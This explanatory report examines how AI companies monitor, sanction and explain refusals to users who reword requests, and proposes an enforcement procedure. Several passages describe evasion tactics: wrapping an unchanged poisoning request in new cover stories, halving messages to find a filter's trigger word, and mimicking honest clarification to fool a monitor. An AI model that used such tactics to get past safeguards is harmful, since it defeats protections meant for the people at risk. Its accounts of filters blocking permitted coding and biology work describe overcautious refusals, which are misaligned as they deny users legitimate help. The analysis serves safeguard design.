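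A sensible monitor would therefore score the series as well as the separate messages. It would check whether each new message fits with what the user said before, and whether the request has changed along with the explanation. After the student names her course, she changes her question to fit it, asking which signs of an overdose a nurse should look for. The poisoner keeps asking the same question each time he changes his story.

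A more careful prober can still pass this check. If he rewords his request, claims to be a nursing student and then narrows the task in a way that suits the claim, he scores 0.3%, the same as the real student. The company sees the same evidence from both, so no choice of ratios can tell them apart.

If enough probers copied the student, the ratios for stating a purpose and narrowing the task would rise to 1, and her score would be about 1.2% instead of 0.3%. Clarifying would then count neither for nor against her. A company that responded by treating clarification as suspicious would penalise honest people for the most helpful thing they can do.

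A low score justifies leaving the account alone, but it doesn't justify answering every question. If an imitator then collects pieces that together amount to instructions for poisoning someone, the monitor should react to the information the replies have already given him.

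## What AI companies do when they suspect an account

In the odds example, there was an 83% chance that a user who twice disguised a request was probing, so about one in six such users would be innocent. The harm to those innocent users depends on how the company uses the score. It might withhold one answer or close the account.

### The wording of the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid people to get around their safeguards, but only Anthropic's rule mentions intent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" without permission, and gives jailbreaking as an example. This version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list "circumventing our safeguards" as a prohibited use. Google prohibits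 "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters", but may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

Anthropic's rule requires an intent to get past the guardrail but not an intent to hurt anyone, so a hobbyist who jailbreaks Claude out of curiosity breaks it. The nursing student doesn't, because she rewords her question to be understood. She probably doesn't break OpenAI's rule either, since "circumventing" usually suggests doing something on purpose. But an OpenAI reviewer who sees a refusal, a rewording and then an answer could call that circumvention without asking why she reworded, while an Anthropic reviewer has to form some view of her purpose. Anthropic also tells users that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

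### From one lost answer to a closed account

The table lists the companies' responses, starting with the one that costs the user least.

| Response | What the user learns | Human review the companies describe |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Whatever the model writes | None |
| The system blocks a message or ends the conversation | That it has done so | None, unless the user contacts support |
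| A weaker model answers (Anthropic) | That the switch has happened | None |
| Warning | That their activity may break the rules, and how to object | If the user objects |
| Temporary suspension | What to do next, and how to appeal | Before the decision in some cases, and on appeal |
| Permanent closure | Usually the reason, and how to appeal | Before the decision in some cases, and on appeal |
| Referral to the police (OpenAI) | Possibly nothing | Yes |

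When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, an older, weaker model answers it, and Anthropic promises to notify the user (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). For requests about building advanced language models, Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and made the switch visible for these requests too, according to the software developer Willison (2026), whose blog reproduces the statement. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 also get a reason for each refusal. Hidden safeguards are especially hard on honest users, who can't clarify a request if they don't know that the system has misjudged it.

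The next step is a warning, which OpenAI says does not restrict the account by itself, though further violations may lead to closure. Anthropic bases its warnings to developers on the amount of violating activity across the developer's whole account, so a business could receive one because of a few of its customers. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold, and members whose own accounts are in good standing can then ask for a review.

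OpenAI's descriptions of human review vary. In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which covers violations of every kind, says only that OpenAI's team "may review" flagged content. A user who has threatened nobody therefore can't be sure that a person read the conversation before OpenAI closed the account. OpenAI says it bans ChatGPT accounts for "egregious behavior" only in very limited circumstances, and more typically issues a warning or blocks the reply.

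Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and after repeated violations it may restrict their Google account as well as their use of its AI products. For someone who keeps their email and photos in that account, this could be a much heavier penalty than losing access to a chatbot.

Reviewers can recognise a pattern only while the company still has the messages. Google keeps prompts and replies from its Gemini developer service for 55 days to detect violations. Anthropic requires messages to Fable 5 and its replies to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the poisoner posed as a pharmacist and then waited three months before posing as a novelist, a reviewer relying on either company's records would see only one of the two stories.

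A person whose account Anthropic has closed can still log in to appeal, delete the account and, depending on the violation, export data. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual. When OpenAI confirms an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

OpenAI contacts the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff first investigate using structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never state the target, method and date. OpenAI does not promise to tell the user about a referral. A reworded question about a dose would fall far below this threshold without some sign of a plan to hurt someone.

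### Errors by the filter and errors in the bans

The share of banned users who are innocent can be much higher than the share of harmless messages that a filter blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million honest users send ten messages each and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 100,000 messages. Suppose the company also bans 1,000 accounts after review, 200 of them by mistake. An honest user's chance of being banned is then 0.02%, but 20% of the banned users are innocent. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.02% without mentioning the 20%.

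Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then reaches only material in the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The approach is reasonable if a mistaken block only means that the user gets one weaker answer. But Anthropic chose to block many people it believed were innocent, so a block is poor evidence against the user, and counting it towards a ban would be unfair.

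Anthropic's announcements are more precise about missed attacks than about false positives. After outside researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The company says only that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests "more often" than before.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. If nearly every biology question had triggered a switch before the update, roughly one in seven would still do so. Some of those are requests in fields such as virology and toxicology that Anthropic still means to block, so one in seven is not a false-positive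 rate.

Research papers report false-positive rates, such as 2.8% for the Zscaler detector, but these come from test conversations rather than a company's customers. A filter with that rate on a popular chatbot would interrupt many honest people every day.

### What appeals reveal about bans

Anthropic publishes its bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The first two rows below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the last from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

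| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic may have started making more mistakes or become better at correcting them. The totals don't show which, because they include bans for every reason, such as using Claude from an unsupported country or breaching Anthropic's terms in other ways. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 11.4 million had tried to get around a safeguard.

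The appeals also don't show what share of banned users were innocent. If the 42,000 people who won were the only innocent ones, Anthropic was wrong in 0.4% of its bans. If the people who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is higher than the first estimate, since some innocent people give up or lose their appeals, but probably lower than the second, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. A better method would be to review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, as the Treasury's auditors did with the IRS seizures.

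OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of their enforcement explain how to appeal but don't give the number of bans, appeals or reversals.

### Three complaints

Individual cases can show how a mistake happens, but stories about bans need checking. One widely shared post contained a message saying that Claude had banned the user and reported them to the authorities. Anthropic said the message was not real, according to BleepingComputer's *Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn't real*.

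A recruiter with the username tanwe tells a more detailed story in the OpenAI forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. They say OpenAI closed their account for "Cyber Abuse" after they pasted in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. The résumés used terms such as "penetration testing" and "exploit development" to describe work that clients had authorised. OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would consider no more. The recruiter concluded that no human had read the appeal because they had seen the same sentence in replies to other users, but a person who had read it carefully could also have sent a standard reply. A member of staff replied to the post, moved the matter to a private support ticket and closed the thread, so neither OpenAI's evidence nor the outcome is public.

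If the recruiter's account is accurate, the classifier reacted to what the candidates had done, and OpenAI attributed their actions to the person who pasted the text. The mistake would resemble the one in Ashley Thomas's case, where prosecutors inferred her purpose from a pattern that other people may have designed.

The evidence about a Japanese manga artist is much thinner. In the first post of the forum thread *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a user writes that OpenAI reportedly suspended the artist for repeatedly asking about weapons for creative purposes, but doesn't name the artist or link to a report. Even if the suspension happened, the post doesn't include the artist's questions. These matter because asking how a rifle looks when a character holds it is very different from asking how to build one and rejecting every answer that leaves out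 the measurements.

Complaints about blocked coding sessions are better supported. yurukusa (2026), in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, collects reports from programmers whose ordinary work triggered Anthropic's cybersecurity filter. They had been loading software onto their own circuit boards, auditing their own systems or making their own programs more secure. Some found that after one block the filter also stopped harmless messages such as "ok" and "continue". yurukusa attributes this to the system rereading the whole conversation at every turn, so that security terms accumulate until almost any message triggers the filter. The site sells a monthly digest about such problems, which gives its owner a reason to overstate how common they are. It also cites The Register, a technology news outlet, which counted two or three reports a month in mid-2025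 and more than thirty in April 2026. Growth in users could explain part of that increase.

Anthropic has acknowledged the general problem, though for Fable 5, a model released after these reports. After the release, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. If yurukusa's explanation is right, the filter is stateful detection based on the wrong evidence. An honest engineer uses more security terms as the work goes on, so counting those terms does not distinguish the engineer from an attacker.

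### Why the filters became stricter

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government gave Anthropic a strong reason to accept more false positives. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak. It found that several of its older and smaller models could produce the same demonstration, and it argued that nearly all new releases would stop if the whole industry recalled models over flaws this narrow. This is Anthropic's side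 of the dispute, and most of the government's evidence is not public.

Anthropic nevertheless built the stricter classifier. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware reported the same sequence, including the increase in blocked coding requests. Anthropic had lost nearly three weeks of access to its newest model because of one narrow jailbreak, while it had received complaints for blocking innocent programmers. Banks over-report for a similar reason.

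However, refusing an honest customer also hurts an AI company, because the customer may take their work to a competitor. This risk helps explain why Anthropic spent the following weeks rewriting its biology rules to let harmless questions through. In August, it said it could have waited to release Fable 5 until the filters were more precise, but that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It had chosen to launch on time with filters that blocked too much.

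On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. The passage does not specify whether the improved classifiers will catch more attacks, block fewer honest people, or both. A pause gives the company time to do both, which it could not do by launching immediately with a wider safety margin.

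### Reporting users to a central body

A ban by one company does little to stop a person who can open an account with another. *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (de Mello Barreto, 2025), therefore argues for central reporting that would alert other developers, and considers two American laws as models.

One law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find to a national centre, but doesn't require them to look for it. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from software that matches files against known abuse material. These reports need little judgment, because possessing the image is itself an offence. A report about probing would depend on the user's purpose, so it would be much more like a suspicious activity report (SAR) than a match with a known image.

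The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act. The Supreme Court upheld its record-keeping rules in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transactions. An AI law could likewise require companies to keep records of certain high-risk patterns without giving the police unrestricted access to them.

de Mello Barreto raises serious objections to both models. If companies must report whatever they find, some may choose not to look, or may move their models onto users' own devices, where they can't look. Conversations with a chatbot can also expose intimate thoughts that a list of deposits doesn't, and American courts have become more protective of revealing digital records since 1974. He suggests limiting any scheme to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Other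 safeguards could include deletion deadlines, independent oversight and a right for users to sue over improper access to their data.

False positives are another objection. If OpenAI wrongly closed the recruiter's account, the recruiter could still use Claude or Gemini. A shared list would exclude the recruiter from all three companies' models because of one company's mistake, and the other companies might treat the listing as independent evidence when it only repeated the first company's judgment. A legal penalty for failing to report would make this worse because companies would over-report, as banks do.

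*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a central body that would collect jailbreaks instead of users' names. Outside researchers often find techniques that work on several companies' models, but their probing breaks the usage policies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about biological, chemical and similar weapons only from approved researchers who sign strict confidentiality agreements. The proposed body would accept reports all year and grade their severity by a common standard. It would then alert every affected developer at once and let the researcher publish after they had had time to fix the flaw.

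This body could not stop the poisoner from trying another company with a new story, and it would depend on the companies' cooperation. But no innocent person would lose an account over a mistaken report about a technique, and a correct report would protect every company's model from anyone who tried the technique next. For nearly all jailbreaks, this proposal is better than sharing names. Sharing names is defensible only in rare cases where a person has reviewed the evidence and found signs of a planned mass attack.

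### A legal right to a reason

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services that store users' content to give specific reasons when they suspend or close an account because that content is illegal or breaks their terms. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also hear complaints and may not leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software.

It is unclear how far this law applies to chatbots. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act and others as outside it, but its overview does not list them. The Act mainly concerns content that users store or pass on to others, so it probably fits a conversation published through a link better than a private question about a medicine. If so, a company that closed the student's account over her private questions might not have to give her reasons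 under the Act.

Where no such law applies, users depend on what the company has promised. OpenAI tells users on its help page to look for the reason in the closure notice, but its moderation page says only that it "may notify" them with details and reasons. British bank customers whose contracts fall under the April 2026 rules have a stronger claim to an explanation.

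## How much a refusal should explain

A company that wants to explain its refusals still has to decide how much to reveal. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer the nursing student's question about the dangerous dose of a medicine. The table lists four things the refusal could reveal and how each would help her and the poisoner.

| What the refusal reveals | What the user would learn | Value to the student | Value to the poisoner |
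|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | The company doesn't allow help with hurting people | Little, since she isn't trying to hurt anyone | None, since he could read it in the usage policy |
| The category | The system took the question to be about poisoning | She finds out that it misread her | He finds out how it classifies this wording |
| An acceptable version | The chatbot can explain the signs of an overdose and what to do about one | A question that gets her a useful answer | The same answer, which doesn't help him poison anyone |
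| The trigger | The filter reacted to the words "dangerous dose" | A phrase to avoid | A phrase to avoid, which is what he was looking for |

A more detailed refusal isn't always riskier. Describing an acceptable version of the request gives the student more information than naming the category does, but it is less useful to the poisoner. Research on how people respond to automated decisions helps explain why.

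### Changing the score or changing what it measures

*Strategic classification* is the study of automated decisions about people who change their behaviour once they know how they will be judged. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might choose pupils by the number of books at home. Parents who learned of this could fill the attic with unread books.

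Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant then changes the attributes the rule uses, if being accepted is worth more than the effort of changing them. Jury scores well by judging people as they were before the changes, so it needs a rule that allows for those changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families with at least 100 books, and that families will buy up to 99 books to get a place. If the school sets the bar at 100, a family with one book can buy its way in. If it sets the bar at 199, only families that started with at least 100 can reach it. The school now makes no mistakes, but a family with exactly 100 books has to buy 99 more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the extra effort or expense required of deserving people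 a *social burden*. An AI company would impose one if it demanded long justifications from everybody because attackers had learned to write short ones.

Some changes are worth encouraging, though. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) mentions a student who studies to raise a test score and learns something by doing so. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define such a change as *improvement* because it changes both the decision and the quality that the decision is supposed to track. *Gaming*, such as buying books and not reading them, changes only the decision.

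They also proved that designing a rule to encourage improvement is as hard as working out what causes what. Their example is an employer that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages gaming if good programmers merely contribute more. Records of past applicants could look the same either way. An AI company likewise can't find out which rewordings are improvements by watching which ones get past its filter, so it needs to know what makes an answer dangerous.

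### What the student should change

A safeguard is supposed to detect whether an answer would give harmful help. Putting the dosage question into a play is gaming, because it changes how the message looks but leaves the same number in the answer. Asking about the signs of an overdose instead changes what information the chatbot would give, which counts as improvement even when the poisoner does it.

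Stating a purpose fits the distinction between improvement and gaming less neatly. The student's purpose was innocent all along, so telling the truth about it is not improvement in Miller, Milli and Hardt's strict sense, but it does correct a mistaken score and let the chatbot fit its answer to what she needs. When the poisoner types the same sentence, he is gaming. If the chatbot refused but promised the full answer to anyone who named a nursing course, he would learn what to type.

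Feedback is useful when an honest user can easily make the suggested change and an attacker can't make it without losing what he came for. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and observed that a spam message no longer serves its purpose once the spammer removes the link to malware. Similarly, the poisoner gives up the number he wanted if he accepts an offer to explain the signs of an overdose.

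In a good refusal, the chatbot would tell the student that her question could be a request for help with poisoning. It would offer to explain how to recognise and treat an overdose, and ask what she is working on so that it can choose the right level of detail. She can then say if her exam requires the number.

A filter that is strict about disguises can make this kind of offer more effective. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that expects gaming and sets a higher standard, which unqualified people can then meet only by improving. But qualified people game more, because they too must meet the higher standard. An honest user who pads a reasonable request with reassuring phrases is doing much the same.

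### What explanations did on Reddit

The largest studies of explained decisions come from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators remove posts, sometimes giving a reason and sometimes silently. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed frustration. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again. Users who got no notice often made up their own theories of how moderation worked.

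This survey measured attitudes, and moderators who explain themselves may also be fairer in other ways. Research on behaviour is more relevant to safeguards. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people who receive explanations are less likely to break the rules later. But a fall in later removals could mean either that users learned to follow the rules or that they learned to avoid being caught. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, point out that research on explanations has not settled which.

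Their own study covers 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025, all with explanations. They used each user's later activity to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes: the user largely stopped posting, kept having posts removed, or did neither, which they called compliance. The probability of compliance averaged 0.88 after removals for formatting violations and 0.77 after removals for harmful or illegal content.

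Whether giving reasons helped depended on the violation. Explanations that spelled out their logic were associated with fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, which a user can fix, but with more when the problem was the account itself, such as being too new. Longer messages were associated with much more repeat offending after harmful content than after account problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, for the most serious violations, a message may stop people from posting but is unlikely to turn them into rule-abiding members.

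Zhou and colleagues had no unexplained removals for comparison, so they can't show how much explaining helps overall. Moderators may also write longer messages to worse offenders, which would make longer messages look harmful even if they aren't. Still, the formatting result fits the theory well. Reasons seem to help when they point to something people can fix.

### How people react to refusals from AI

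Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine having an innocent or malicious reason for a question, then rate the reply. They collected 3,840 ratings across five kinds of reply. People disliked a bare refusal most and preferred a refusal with a reason to one without. Apart from full help, they liked partial compliance best, meaning general information without usable details. It provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a bare refusal. The purpose people had imagined made very little difference to their ratings.

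The most popular kind of refusal is partial compliance, which the researchers defined as deliberately vague and free of any statement of refusal. Its serious flaw is that a user may not notice that anything is missing. The student has no reason to clarify her request if she thinks the chatbot has already answered it. The OpenSafeIntent tests also showed that general answers aren't reliably safe, so a chatbot would do better to give a safe, concrete answer and say in a sentence what it left out.

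Explanations also stop helping if refusals are too frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true and false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction went from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance.

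These refusals were for lack of knowledge rather than safety, and a reason such as conflicting information gave people nothing to act on. Offering an acceptable version of the request might have worked better. The participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. A company that chose its refusals by customer satisfaction alone could therefore end up with a chatbot that gives people false answers instead of refusing.

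When chatbots explain a refusal, they usually give a moral or legal reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals by reason and wording. About 70% appealed to harm, ethics or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% claimed inability. About 55% offered to help with something else, including empty offers to change the subject, and 39% supplied a real alternative.

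All of these requests were harmful, so the percentages don't show how these models refuse honest people. But a model that mistakes the student for a poisoner may well refuse her in the same style. If it responded with a moral judgment, she would learn that her question was objectionable but not how to change it. She might reasonably protest, but in CarryOnBench Zheng and colleagues found that protesting or rewording led to less useful replies than explaining did.

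### The case for vague refusals

The argument against explaining is that every detail helps a prober narrow his search. Suppose a filter reacts to one word in a sixteen-word message. If the refusal names the word, the prober can replace it immediately. Otherwise, he can send half the words, see whether the filter blocks them, and keep halving until he finds the trigger, which takes four messages. Most modern filters react to meaning as well as single words, so a real search would usually take longer.

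This example supports hiding the trigger, even though hiding it doesn't stop the search. Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", because outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, though they accepted that some classifiers might need it. Secrecy does force the prober to send more messages, which a monitor that reads the whole series can detect. Honest users lose little, because knowing the trigger mostly encourages them to game the filter too. An engineer who learns that the word "exploit" blocked her debugging session may delete the word and still not know what the company allows.

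Whether to reveal the category is harder to judge. A prober who sees his question move from "poisoning" to "medical education" knows he is making progress. But the student can't correct a misreading she doesn't know about. For most subjects, naming a broad category without a score seems a fair compromise. For biological weapons, a company could reasonably reveal only the rule, because a successful search could lead to many deaths. Some legitimate biologists would then have to guess what went wrong.

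Keeping the whole rule secret can also make decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people have to guess a rule, minus the error rate when they know it:

price of opacity = errors under a hidden rule − errors under a published rule

In the school example, suppose the bar is still 199 books but the school hides it, and families guess from their neighbours' results that it is 190. The families that started with 100 to 189 books will all buy just enough to reach 190, and the school will reject them all. This small error has a large effect because so many families aim for the same number.

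Ghalme and colleagues proved that, when people respond to a slightly wrong guess in this way, a published rule would have accepted everyone whose result changes. In experiments with data on loan requests, hiding the rule could do the most harm to applicants with few social connections, because they had fewer other people's results to learn from. These results show that secrecy can hurt the institution as well as the people it judges. They don't prove that publishing is always better, because hiding the rule can also reduce the institution's errors.

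### How vague refusals create false flags

A family in this model applies once, but a chatbot user can keep trying. If the student receives only a bare refusal, she doesn't know whether the system misread her request, blocked a particular word or never discusses the subject. She might replace "dangerous" with "toxic", then with "unsafe", then ask for a scene in a hospital. She is now searching for a wording that works, and her pattern of requests would look much like the poisoner's to a monitor.

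Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses 10,000 users, of whom 100 are probing. A monitor flags anyone who tries three new wordings without adding information, and 90 of the probers do this. The table shows what happens if 20% of the other 9,900 users also do it after a refusal without an explanation, and 5% do it after a refusal with one.

| Type of refusal | Probers flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
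|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Explained | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The company would have more than tripled the accuracy of its flags without changing the monitor.

False flags can lead to more refusals. If a company counts the student's guesses as violations and tightens its filters in response, it may block her next harmless question too, and she will have to start guessing again.

The individual steps are plausible, and Kireyev's chat logs show that most people who write again after a refusal retry or rephrase. But none of these studies tests all the steps together, and the fall from 20% to 5% is only an assumption. A company could test it by randomly assigning users to receive either bare refusals or explained ones. It would then compare how many people the monitor flagged, how many of those its reviewers cleared, and how many jailbreaks succeeded. The last figure is essential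 because explanations would not be worth giving if they kept honest users from being flagged but let many more attackers through.

### When silence is justified

The reasons for secrecy in banking are strongest when a case is still open, the secrecy is temporary, and disclosure would do real harm. Applying the same three conditions to AI companies gives different results for a secret investigation, an unannounced change of model and an unexplained ban.

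Suppose OpenAI's staff refer a user to the police because his conversations show a plan to attack someone. Telling him about the referral could lead him to destroy evidence or act sooner, so silence is justified while the police investigate. The silence should end when they arrest him or close the investigation, for the same reasons that a bank's silence about a report should not last forever.

Anthropic's original hidden limits on Fable 5 are much harder to defend. They applied to anyone who asked for certain help with building language models, so there was no particular case to protect, and the policy had no built-in end date. Secrecy might have done some good, since a prober who doesn't know he has been caught may waste time on worse answers. But an honest developer would waste the same time and might also build something on those answers. Anthropic can announce the switch, as it now does,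 without revealing what triggered it.

A person whose account a company has closed already knows that something is wrong, so staying silent won't keep them unaware. If the police are still investigating, the company may need to withhold its evidence for a while. Otherwise it should tell the person which rule they broke, what they did and roughly when. The recruiter who lost an account after pasting in candidates' résumés needed to know whether the résumés were the problem. If they were, the recruiter could have explained them, and OpenAI would not have had to reveal how its classifier weighs security terms. An attacker could learn from the same kind of notice which session was detected, and that might help him with his next account. That harm is real, but it is smaller than the harm of making innocent people appeal against an accusation they have to guess.

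## A procedure that spares people who clarify

This section proposes an eight-step procedure for dealing with users who ask again after a refusal. It draws on evidence from banks, chatbots and online forums. Companies already take some of the steps, but nobody has tested them all together.

1. Decide each answer on what it would enable. The company asks whether it would still be comfortable having given the answer if the user's story were false, and it takes into account what its earlier replies have already told this user. It can then use the story to make the answer more helpful without having to believe it.
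2. Treat a refusal followed by rewording as no evidence of wrongdoing by itself. Honest people reword too, sometimes on the company's own advice. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reproduces the notice a user gets when the system flags a chat as a possible cybersecurity risk: "If this seems wrong, try rephrasing your request." A company can't fairly give that advice and then count the new wording against the user.
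3. Score what changed between attempts. A narrower request, or a purpose that fits what the user said before, lowers the score. A new story wrapped around an unchanged request raises it. Blocks that came only from a deliberate safety margin don't count.
4. Ask before accusing. The chatbot should put the same question about purpose to everyone who makes that type of request, so that the question doesn't tell a prober how suspicious he looks. IRS agents spoke to very few owners before seizing their money, and so they heard the reasonable explanations too late.
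5. Match the sanction to the strength of the evidence. A company needs little evidence to withhold one answer, which it can easily put right, and much more to close an account.
6. Let old flags expire. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and an honest user sends ten messages a day. She will collect about 36 false flags in a year. If each flag expires after thirty days, she will have about three at a time.
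7. Give reasons, and have a person read the conversation, before closing an account. The reviewer should read the messages in order, including the refusals, and write down why no innocent explanation fits. A different person should decide any appeal.
8. Audit a random sample of sanctioned accounts, as the Treasury's inspector general did with the IRS seizures. If outside auditors found mistakes in 60 of 300 closures, the true share would probably be between 15% and 25%. They should also sample accounts that reviewers cleared, because reviewers who answer only for wrongful closures will learn to close nothing.

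The table shows one way to match responses to evidence. The time limits are illustrative.

| What the company has seen | What it does | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, objections or clarification after a refusal | Answers what it safely can and says what it left out | No effect on the account |
| One disguised request | Declines it and asks what the user needs | After 30 days |
| Several disguises, or stories that contradict each other | Tightens its filters on that subject and has a person read the series | After 30 days, or sooner if the reviewer clears the user |
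| Evasion that a reviewer has confirmed | Sends a warning that names the rule and the messages | After a year |
| More confirmed evasion after the warning | Suspends or closes the account, with reasons | If an appeal succeeds |
| Signs of a plan to hurt somebody | Suspends the account at once and reviews it within a day | When the reviewer decides |

Because flags expire after a month, a prober who waits that long after each attempt always starts with a clean record, but he can make only about twelve attempts a year. If flags never expired, the company would penalise honest people for using the chatbot a lot. For biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, a company could reasonably keep flags for much longer.

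### Four users

The nursing student asks what dose of a common medicine becomes dangerous. The chatbot explains the signs of an overdose and how to respond to one, says that it has left out the dose, and asks what she is working on. She rewords the question, then adds that her exam covers the dose. Standard textbooks print it, so the company has decided to accept the risk of giving it to someone who is lying. The chatbot gives her the dose, along with advice on getting help in an emergency. Her rewording doesn't affect her score. Her explanation helped because the chatbot could tell from it which answer she needed, and a poisoner who gave the same explanation would have received the same dose.

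A novelist wants a character to make an undetectable poison and asks a chatbot for the recipe. The chatbot declines but offers to write the scene without it. He replies that this is ridiculous, then that every thriller does it, then that he will take his work elsewhere. A company that restricted everyone after three refusals would now restrict him, but here his score doesn't change because he has disguised nothing. The chatbot can ask what the reader should see and hear, and draft a few lines to show what it can do. Without the recipe, he loses only a detail that his readers don't need. He may still leave angry, but the company can't prevent that without giving the recipe to anyone who claims to be writing a thriller.

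A security tester who looks after a small firm's website has installed a patch for a published flaw. She asks for a working *exploit* (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) to check that the patch works. An attacker would ask for the same program. In a similar example OpenAI published in May 2026, its default model declined to write the exploit and offered safer tools, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. A user OpenAI had verified got the exploit. The tester should therefore get the scanner immediately, with directions for getting verified. If she tries to trick the filter in the meantime, she will be flagged, but a reviewer can ask her about the website before sending a warning.

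The prober asks how to poison somebody without getting caught. He asks as a pharmacist, as a novelist and as a worried parent, then puts the question in a play. The chatbot refuses each time, because answering any version would give him the same method. He ignores its offers of safer help and changes his story again. His score climbs because he keeps giving new explanations for the same request, and a reviewer reads the messages and sends him a warning. If he carries on, the company closes his account for evading its safeguards. The reviewer doesn't need to decide whether he meant to poison anyone, and shouldn't accuse him of it, since a bored hobbyist could have sent the same messages.

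### Where the procedure still errs

The procedure works worst against a prober who imitates clarification. His messages match the student's, so he gets the same score, and a reviewer who read them would see nothing wrong.

The company can limit the damage an imitator does only by controlling its answers. If it follows the first step, the imitator learns only what the company was prepared to tell a liar. That protection matters most in fields where imitation is easy, such as biology, where Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

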